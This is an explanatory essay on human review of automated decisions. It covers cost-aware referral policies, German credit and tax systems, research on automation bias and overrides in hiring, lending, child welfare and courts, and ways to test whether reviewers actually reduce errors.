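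The formulas so far allow any number of referrals, but an office has a fixed number of staff. The simplest adjustment is to rank cases by how much money a review is expected to save. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if there is time for *k* reviews, the cheapest policy is to refer the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, leaving out any case where the expected saving is negative.

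Suppose our underwriter removes a fifth of the expected loss and has time to review one of three applicants, whose chances of default are 5%, 9% and 50%. Reviewing the 9% applicant saves £50 after the cost of the review, and reviewing either of the others saves £10. The 50% applicant's outcome is the hardest to predict, but reviewing them saves less than reviewing the 9% applicant because the bank would otherwise refuse them, and wrongly refusing a good customer costs it only £500.

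Each extra review also saves no more than the one before it, so managers can estimate what another underwriter would be worth.

Cases arrive over time, though, so Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue to the calculation. Their software compares the expected loss from a wrong automatic answer with the total loss from referring the case, including the extra wait for later cases. The threshold for referral changes with the backlog, and when the queue is full the software refers nothing. They tested this with language models answering mathematics and medical exam questions. Allowing for the queue made a large difference when experts couldn't finish each case before the next arrived, and none when they could. The model assumes that the experts are always right.

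For a lender, this would mean that an applicant whose case would go to an underwriter on a quiet day might be refused automatically on a busy one. That is efficient, but the applicant could reasonably call it arbitrary. The lender could instead let cases wait or hire more staff.

Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite the case of a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was normal. Their software counts the cases a reviewer has handled and changes its referrals accordingly, so late in a session it may decide a hard case itself that it would have referred earlier. In image classification tests, it was more accurate than methods that assume a reviewer's performance never changes. The reviewers were again simulated, and all recovered fully between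 sessions. One started at 90% accuracy, rose to 100% and then declined towards 70%.

Most methods in this research also learn their referral rule from a fixed set of past cases. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method for learning what each reviewer is good at during the work, subject to long-run limits on their workload. This is closer to conditions in a real office, where staff come and go.

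### Confident mistakes

Referring cases by confidence has a more basic weakness, because the software calculates its confidence from the applicant's file and can't detect mistakes in it. The woman applying for a car loan had someone else's missed payments on her file. Suppose these lead the software to estimate a 95% chance of default, when her real chance is 3%. Even under the widest band in the table, the software refuses her without a review, because it calculates the expected cost of refusing her as only £25.

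The probabilities can be wrong even when the file is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals if the estimated probabilities contain errors. Very small changes in confidence scores can also have large effects. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) examined a rule that accepted a language model's answers to mathematics problems if their score was at least 0.9. Adjusting the scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. The paper also shows that a score can be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another, and that checking the scores alone can miss this.

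Lenders have particular trouble estimating the risk of the people they refuse. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted. Statisticians try to fill this gap with methods called reject inference, but according to the paper, the bank's data can't determine the quantity these methods try to correct for. The upper end of a referral band, at 60% or 92%, is therefore where the bank has the least evidence that its risk estimates are accurate.

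One remedy is to refer cases to a person based on what is at stake, regardless of the software's confidence, as Canada's directive does with its impact levels. A bank could send every mortgage refusal to an underwriter. This gives the reviewer a chance to catch mistakes the software made with high confidence in the most serious cases, but the reviewer will also spend a lot of time on correct decisions, and mistakes in lower-stakes cases won't be caught.

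Another remedy is to refer some cases at random. If a bank sends 1,000 of its 100,000 automatic decisions to underwriters and they find 20 mistakes, it can estimate that there are about 2,000 in total. The review directly helps only 20 people, but the bank learns that its high-confidence decisions have a problem. Software that refers only low-confidence cases would never collect this evidence. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system can overestimate its accuracy at one confidence level after a few lucky results, stop referring those cases, and so never get the feedback that would correct the error. They propose assuming the worst about each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases.

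An underwriter who reviews a random sample of refusals can spot a file that belongs to the wrong person, but can't prove that a refused applicant would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse.

### Yellow lights in German lending

German banks use a simple version of the referral band. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million by holding a roundtable and interviewing 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The software gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who can consider other information and decide largely independently of the software. The interviewees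 said these systems follow rules set by management and don't use machine learning, although some staff who worked with the systems called them AI.

The yellow light appears only for cases that are doubtful under the rules. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income, which leads to a negative result. Another bank employee remembered a home loan for parents on parental leave that a colleague suggested handling entirely by hand. In both cases, a member of staff noticed that the software's categories didn't fit and bypassed the software. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and recommend that designers allow for it.

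This safeguard depends on the applicant meeting someone. An internal banking expert complained that online applications have no free-text field, so customers can't explain anything the form doesn't ask about. The man with the severance payment might well have been refused if he had applied online.

The interviews are better evidence of how referral works than of whether it improves decisions. Züger and colleagues didn't compare the analysts' results with those of full automation, and bank staff have a reason to value their own judgement. But some of the staff's accounts were unflattering. One adviser said that colleagues in the credit department turned down sound business customers because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted.

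### German tax returns

German tax offices combine several ways of choosing which returns go to an official. Under the Fiscal Code, an office can assess a return fully automatically if there is no reason for an official to deal with it. A software risk management system checks returns and picks out those that need an official's attention. The law also requires a random selection of returns for full checks, and officials can choose others themselves. Taxpayers who think something about their return needs explaining can send it to an official by writing in a free-text box, which Kracht calls the "qualified free-text field" in *Die Mitwirkungspflichten bei der Datenübermittlung durch Dritte*.

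The box lets taxpayers who know that their case is unusual get a person involved before the decision, instead of having to appeal afterwards. It can catch cases that a risk filter would miss because nothing in the figures suggests they are unusual. The online loan forms don't offer this option. The box helps only taxpayers who realise that their case is unusual.

Full automation is still the exception. It covered 12.9% of income tax assessments in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the federal government's figures in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). In Baden-Württemberg it reached 18% in 2025, and the state's finance ministry says in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that the risk filter uses no AI. North Rhine-Westphalia, by contrast, planned to start testing an AI module alongside the filter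 in four tax offices in May 2025, according to PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025).

An official still handles more than four in five tax returns. Kube (2021) notes in *Steuer 4.0* that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return.

That shortage of time has undermined the random checks. They are meant to show what the risk filter misses, but they can do so only if officials examine the selected returns more closely than usual. Rhineland-Palatinate's audit court (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz) found in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that the state's tax offices had handled the randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than the rest. Superficial checks find few errors, which makes the filter look better than it is.

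Bavaria's auditors found similar defects and criticised the handling of random cases. The finance ministry considered setting up special quality teams but decided against it, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they helped. The auditors replied that there could hardly be any evidence, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams. In November 2024 the ministry reported that it had covered the subject in meetings and training. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the auditors accepted that the ministry had largely dealt with their concerns, although training alone doesn't give officials more time to check a return.

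## What people do when a machine recommends a decision

People who review a case usually see the software's answer, such as a score for an underwriter or a ranking for a recruiter, and often see it before reading the file. They can respond badly in three ways. They may follow wrong advice, which is called automation bias. They may show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it outperforms people, and reject correct advice. Or they may follow advice about some groups and override it about others, which is called selective adherence.

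Ordinary records rarely show which of these is happening, so some researchers study invented cases instead. Others give the software to a randomly chosen half of the staff and then compare the two groups. One team used a fault that had shown staff the wrong scores.

Researchers can test whether software improves staff decisions by comparing staff who see its score with staff who don't. To test whether staff improve on the software's decisions, researchers have to compare staff who see the score with the software deciding alone.

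### Hiring

The best-known study of hiring suggests that managers who overrule software often do so badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) used records from 15 firms recruiting for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. Workers stayed about 25% longer once a site had introduced the test. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training.

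Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Across 445 recruiters, an exception rate one standard deviation above average was associated with hires staying 6% to 7% less time in the job, even among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants.

A recruiter might reply that the green applicants were weak that month. The researchers could partly check this, because the firms later hired some of the applicants they had rejected. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red applicant later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise. There was also no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers at the six firms with data on output.

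The study was not an experiment, and its records don't include job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like someone who had overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. But the jobs were simple, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The study also doesn't show that every exception was wrong, and recruiters who made few exceptions may have chosen them well.

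Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found the opposite problem. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five candidates' CVs and pick three for interview. The researchers had matched four of the candidates on quality, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. The moderate level copied the bias the researchers had measured in real language models. These were the results for well-paid jobs.

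| Advice | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and reduced the severe bias by about ten percentage points. The advice influenced even some of those who rated it as poor.

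However, participants couldn't tell from the files that the advice was wrong, because the four serious candidates were equally good. Someone with no preference between them could reasonably let the software break the tie. The discrimination shows up only over many choices, and each participant made four. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time won't notice a biased ranking. The software never recommended an unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether recruiters would follow such a recommendation. The participants were also online volunteers, many with little hiring experience, and their choices didn't affect whether anyone got or lost a job.

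Professionals with money at stake behaved differently in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The "applicants" were real people who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done more sums or repaid more.

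About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third got advice from a "generic" model that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had.

Participants often ignored the software's advice, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the software. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

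The generic model's bias still affected participants' decisions. Participants without software tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic model, which preferred men, discriminated against women. The generic model also made them more likely to choose Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. A high rate of overrides therefore doesn't prove that staff are correcting the software's bias, because they may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

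The two experiments probably differ so much partly because of the candidates. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose between people who looked equally good. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just written down which characteristics they preferred.

### Lending

Lenders have done better with their overrides in some cases. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service that scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for moving the limit up or down based on their own knowledge.

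Over the next two months, overdue payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which the software had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for customers that were listed on the stock market or active on social media.

Suppliers with the slider had more late payments from customers that many suppliers were competing for. They may have accepted this on purpose, since their total orders also grew much faster than those of the other suppliers. The model was built to predict late payment, but the suppliers also wanted to make sales, so an override can be sensible even when it looks like a mistake by the software's measure.

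Two months is a short time to judge credit. The researchers also had not registered their customer groups in advance, which makes chance findings more likely, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could still depart somewhat from the recommended limits, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study at a Chinese lender to small businesses, measures what loan officers add to a much more powerful model. The lender's software draws on more than 20,000 variables, uses language models to read some of the material, and recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

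Across about 18,500 loans approved in 2024, the loan officers' decisions earned less than the software's terms would have, by about 0.5% of the loan on average. The officers did better than the software on 52% of loans, but a small number of very bad decisions outweighed those gains.

That average depends on generous assumptions about the software. The software recommended refusing 61% of these loans, yet Chen and colleagues calculate its profit as if the lender had made them on the software's terms. They also assume that borrowers would have accepted the software's average interest rate of about 18%, when the officers charged 14.5%. The figure therefore reflects loan terms more than whether the officers were right to approve. It also excludes applicants whom the officers turned down.

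Loan officers added more value when their notes recorded information the software was unlikely to have, such as the story behind a lawsuit or a son's promise to help pay the interest. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays. They also did worse with complicated applications, especially when they had overridden a recommendation to refuse.

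This is a concern for the referral systems described earlier, which often send the hardest cases to people. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found something similar. Automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did worse on riskier and more complex ones. The experiment compared people with software and didn't test overrides, but it suggests that cases that are hard for software can be even harder for people.

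Loan officers may do better if they have a specific reason for suspicion. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the software's recommendation. Their overrides became more accurate but not much more frequent. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict each other, and overriding too often made decisions worse. Most of the gain came from fewer wrongful refusals, and risky approvals did not rise significantly. Lu gives no figures for the size of these effects, so we can't tell how much a bank would gain.

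### Child welfare

The strongest real-world case of people catching software errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener sees a risk score from 1 to 20 and decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these with the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

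The screeners were good at spotting families whose displayed score was too low, and were more likely to have those families investigated. Their suspicions were often justified. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited. Of all reports investigated after the tool was introduced, 21% led to a new case and another 23% were linked to a case that was already open.

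The screeners had other information besides the score, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit a worrying report. But social workers visited only the families that the screeners had selected, so nobody knows how many underestimated cases the screeners missed. A social worker's decision to open a case is also a human judgement and doesn't prove that the child was in danger.

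In a follow-up study of the same tool, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the screeners' decisions than they would have been if the software had decided alone. The disparities had not changed since before the tool was introduced, so the screeners seem to have prevented the software from widening them.

Two randomised trials have since tested whether such scores help. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers access to an algorithm in a trial with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and Black children came under less surveillance. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at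 highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Fewer children were later reported again, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

Grimon and Mills use the better measure of harm, since a repeat report shows only that someone suspects harm. Both trials show that a score can help people who remain free to disagree with it. They compare workers with a score to workers without one, so they don't measure how much the freedom to disagree contributed.

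### Courts

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and some use them in sentencing. The scores have often changed judges' decisions less than the designers hoped.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Results from about 1,900 cases, published in 2023, showed that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release. In a 2025 paper on the same trial, Imai and different colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the software automatically would generally have been worse, because more people would have been given cash bail unnecessarily. The trial covered only one county, and the assessment was a simple points-based one, so a better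 model might have been more accurate than the judge.

In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic details.

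A court therefore can't tell from the average alone whether discretion is helping. Banning overrides would have improved the decisions of most of these judges but worsened those of the best.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a score for the risk of reoffending. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were consistently lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age.

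This leniency is an error if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for less punishment, because young people are less to blame for what they do. The judges were applying a principle that the score did not include. Some of what researchers record as algorithm aversion may be this kind of disagreement.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose managers choose software to serve a social goal, while caseworkers make the final decisions about training places. In the paper's simulation, caseworkers whose aims differed from the managers' had a significant effect on the outcome even when they could change only a limited share of the recommendations.

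### Following advice about some people but not others

Overall override rates can hide selective adherence. If a benefits office overrides 10% of fraud flags, the rate is the same whether officials clear flagged people at random or clear mostly those from their own ethnic group.

In a Dutch experiment with 904 participants, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, people followed a prediction about someone more readily when it matched a stereotype about that person's group. This happened whether the prediction came from software or a human expert, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to machines. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the effect disappeared. This was shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal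 had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect might return as memories of the scandal fade.

In a study of real bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as much with software as without it. This counts against the worry that biased staff use neutral advice to discriminate more precisely, but it also means the advice didn't reduce the influence of those preferences.

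Removing gender or race from the software may not help either. In ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis describes a mathematical model in which leaving a protected characteristic out of the algorithm can increase the disparity between groups when a biased person makes the final decision. For example, a manager who wrongly believes women perform worse might see a score that ignores gender and mark women down to make up for it. The manager would have less reason to adjust the score if they knew it already took gender into account. The result is theoretical, but it gives regulators a reason to test the decisions people make with the software as well as the software's own output.

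### When an override helps

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

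What these averages mean for an organisation depends on whether the law requires a person to decide. A benefit agency that must have an official decide can expect software to help that official, but a lender that could legally automate its decisions has less reason to think that adding an employee will make them more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used volunteers on short tasks, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to any particular office.

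Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied what people do when they can adjust a recommendation, in an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict, from short profiles, how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. The model was chosen by 66% of students when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and this share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust it.

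The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss wasn't statistically significant for estimates from the model. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust them, they made smaller changes. An organisation that hopes its staff will catch serious errors needs them to do the reverse. Practice may not solve this, since participants in an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

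The students had no private information about the people in the profiles, but Allegheny's call screeners had other information about the families, and the suppliers in the slider experiment knew things about small firms that left few public traces. The best explanation for the successful overrides is that the person had relevant information that the software didn't.

But private information isn't enough. The recruiters studied by Hoffman and colleagues had information from interviews that the test lacked, yet those who relied most on that information did worse. A recruiter can learn from an interview that an applicant is charming, which may have little to do with whether they will stay in a call centre. Personal ties and sales targets can also give someone with good information a reason to ignore it, as they seem to have done at the Chinese lender.

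A loan officer considering an override could ask whether they have information that the software lacks and that bears on the outcome. For example, the officer may know that the missed payments on an applicant's record belong to someone else, which is a good reason to override. A bad feeling about the applicant is a poor reason unless the officer can say where it comes from.

### Better models

As software improves, people need to be more selective about overriding it if they are to improve the results. Suppose a reviewer overrides 60% of the software's mistakes and 5% of its correct answers. If there are only two possible answers, overriding a mistake always corrects it. The results for 1,000 cases then depend on how often the software is wrong.

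| Software's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 15 fewer |
| 4% | 24 | 48 | 24 more |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 37 more |

The reviewer is equally skilled in each row. But at an error rate of 2%, the software gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so to correct more errors than they introduce, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 10%, they need to be only more than nine times as likely.

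The reviewer's skill may also decline, and people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one. In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices became complacent, and that simple practice didn't eliminate the problem.

On the other hand, a person may find the remaining mistakes easier to recognise. A better model using the same credit file might predict defaults more accurately but still reject the woman whose record shows someone else's missed payments. An employee who phoned her could find the error in a minute. The table also gives all errors equal weight. If wrongful refusals do far more harm than bad loans, a reviewer who mainly prevents wrongful refusals could be worth keeping even if total errors rise.

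How long people keep this advantage depends on what information the software can collect. The suppliers with the slider had already lost it in 2019 for customers with social media accounts. The Chinese lender's officers still added information in 2024 by asking questions and recording the answers, but software can now do that too. The studies described here mostly used points systems, conventional statistical models or simulated advice, so they can't show how loan officers or caseworkers would respond to the strongest models of late 2026. A model that interviews the applicant, checks the documents and gives a fluent explanation might leave fewer errors to catch but make the remaining ones more convincing.

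More accurate predictions would not settle the disagreement in Virginia's courts. A judge who knew for certain whether a 19-year-old would reoffend would still have to decide how much the defendant's age should reduce the sentence.

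## Designing and testing a human review step

An organisation can make useful overrides more likely by giving reviewers relevant information that the software lacks, for example by letting them phone the applicant. It can also test whether the review reduces errors, which isn't obvious from the usual statistics.

### What a reviewer needs

European regulators broadly agree on what makes human involvement meaningful. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the job. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned similar conditions into questions for organisations in its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The final version followed that July and also covers workload, authority and training, according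 to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

British organisations are still waiting for final guidance. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. A later impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Information Commission has since replaced the ICO, and its November report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

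London's councils have their own advice from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which prefers "humans in the lead" to "humans in the loop". LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* says that someone must always be able to control the process, explain what happened and respond to residents, which goes beyond the legal minimum. The accompanying legal report, Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), calls for timely, meaningful and competent review. It also infers from the UK GDPR that organisations must train reviewers and check the quality of their work.

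Reviewers need independent information because someone who sees only a score can do little but accept it or guess. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of software that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider facts like this.

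Reviewers also need enough time, and the Dutch authority says how much depends on the decision. Daily targets are a warning sign. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices when their income records didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that managers set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and that many staff processed the notices without reviewing them properly.

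Competence includes knowing the software's weaknesses. The Dutch authority suggests asking whether reviewers know how often the software is wrong, and whether they could make the decision without it. If no single reviewer understands both the subject and the software, it proposes using a team. The EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists in which those at all levels of experience were less accurate when the software made a wrong suggestion. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training.

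Poland's job centres show why reviewers need real authority and protection from punishment. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Staff had a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change, and according to research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer warned them that "the Ministry will check it". Advisers changed fewer than 1% of the software's classifications.

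The UK regulator said in 2019 that reviewers must feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The Dutch authority agrees that organisations shouldn't punish reviewers for mistakes, but says organisations should still check the quality of the reviewers' work.

A reviewer can have all of this and still work against the person concerned. In another of the Dutch examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, so more time and better information would only help them find reasons to refuse.

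Courts look for similar evidence. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian case in which several controls counted against treating decisions as solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to assess cases independently, kept records, discussed results with the people affected and offered an independent review.

### How much a person can contribute

A well-prepared reviewer can't achieve much if the software limits them to too narrow a question. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify set-ups by how much the person contributes to the computation. They treat the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can query an outside source and use the answers.

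| Set-up | Mathematical equivalent | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Total function: the software always reaches an answer by itself | An officer watches the decisions go out |
| Single action at the end | Many-one reduction: the software asks one question, and the reply is the final answer | An officer clicks "approve" or "refuse" on each file |
| Involved interaction | Turing reduction: the software can ask several questions and use each reply in further calculations | An underwriter corrects an income figure, and the software recalculates and asks about a second address |

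A single human action at the end is weak because it depends on what the software passes on. Suppose the software turns an application *x* into a question *f*(*x*), and the officer's answer is *h*(*f*(*x*)). If two applicants deserve different decisions but the software shows the same screen for both, an officer who relies on the screen cannot tell them apart. The woman with someone else's missed payments on her file would look just like someone who had really missed them.

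This classification differs from the earlier distinction between constitutive and corrective roles. An officer who must click before anything happens has a constitutive role but contributes only one answer.

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the ways a set-up can fail into five groups. These are their groups with examples from lending:

- the AI, such as a model that gives wrong risk estimates,
- the process, such as a quota that leaves two minutes per file,
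- the interface, such as a screen that hides the source of a missed payment,
- the person, such as a tired or biased officer,
- outside circumstances, such as a credit bureau that won't release its data.

Only one of the five is about the person, so an organisation that responds to every failure by retraining its reviewers will often fix the wrong thing. However, the classification describes only how much a person could contribute, and an underwriter with ten opportunities to correct the software can fail to use any of them.

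### What the override rate can't tell you

Organisations also have to show that their review works. In August, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to ensure that when software selects someone as a risk, significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst acknowledged the regulator's concern that it sometimes lacked such intervention or couldn't yet demonstrate it.

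The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer overrides 48 of the decisions, correcting 20 mistakes but also overturning 28 correct decisions. The 30 missed mistakes and 28 new ones make 58 errors, eight more than the software made alone. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Errors left |
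|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides 40 cases at random | 4% | 2 | 38 | 86 |
| The reviewer in the example | 4.8% | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| Makes no mistakes | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last three reviewers have almost the same override rate, but the number of errors left after their review ranges from 0 to 86. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure makes it reasonable to suspect automation bias, but all three reviewers would produce a similar figure. A high override rate is no easier to interpret, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

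The share of overrides that were correct is more useful. If there are only two possible answers, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, 20 of the 48 overrides (42%) were correct.

The agency could find this out by having experts decide the 48 cases again without seeing either earlier answer. It would need more than one batch, because 20 out of 48 is close enough to half that it could be bad luck. The experts should also check some of the 952 cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. These contain the 30 missed errors, so a random sample of 100 would include about three of them.

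### Time, planted errors and trials

The time spent on each case is more useful for detecting poor reviews than for confirming good ones. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated system. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Eight minutes could mean that the reviewer read carefully or took a break, so it helps to record which documents they opened as well.

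An organisation can also plant errors and see which reviewers notice them. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and then tells screeners whether they caught them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a similar method for automated decisions, called "mystery shopping". A bank might give an underwriter a made-up file that wrongly includes another person's debts. It should also include made-up files that the software got right, since otherwise an underwriter who overrides everything would get a perfect score. The bank also has to make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant.

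Testing reviewers with planted errors takes a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%.

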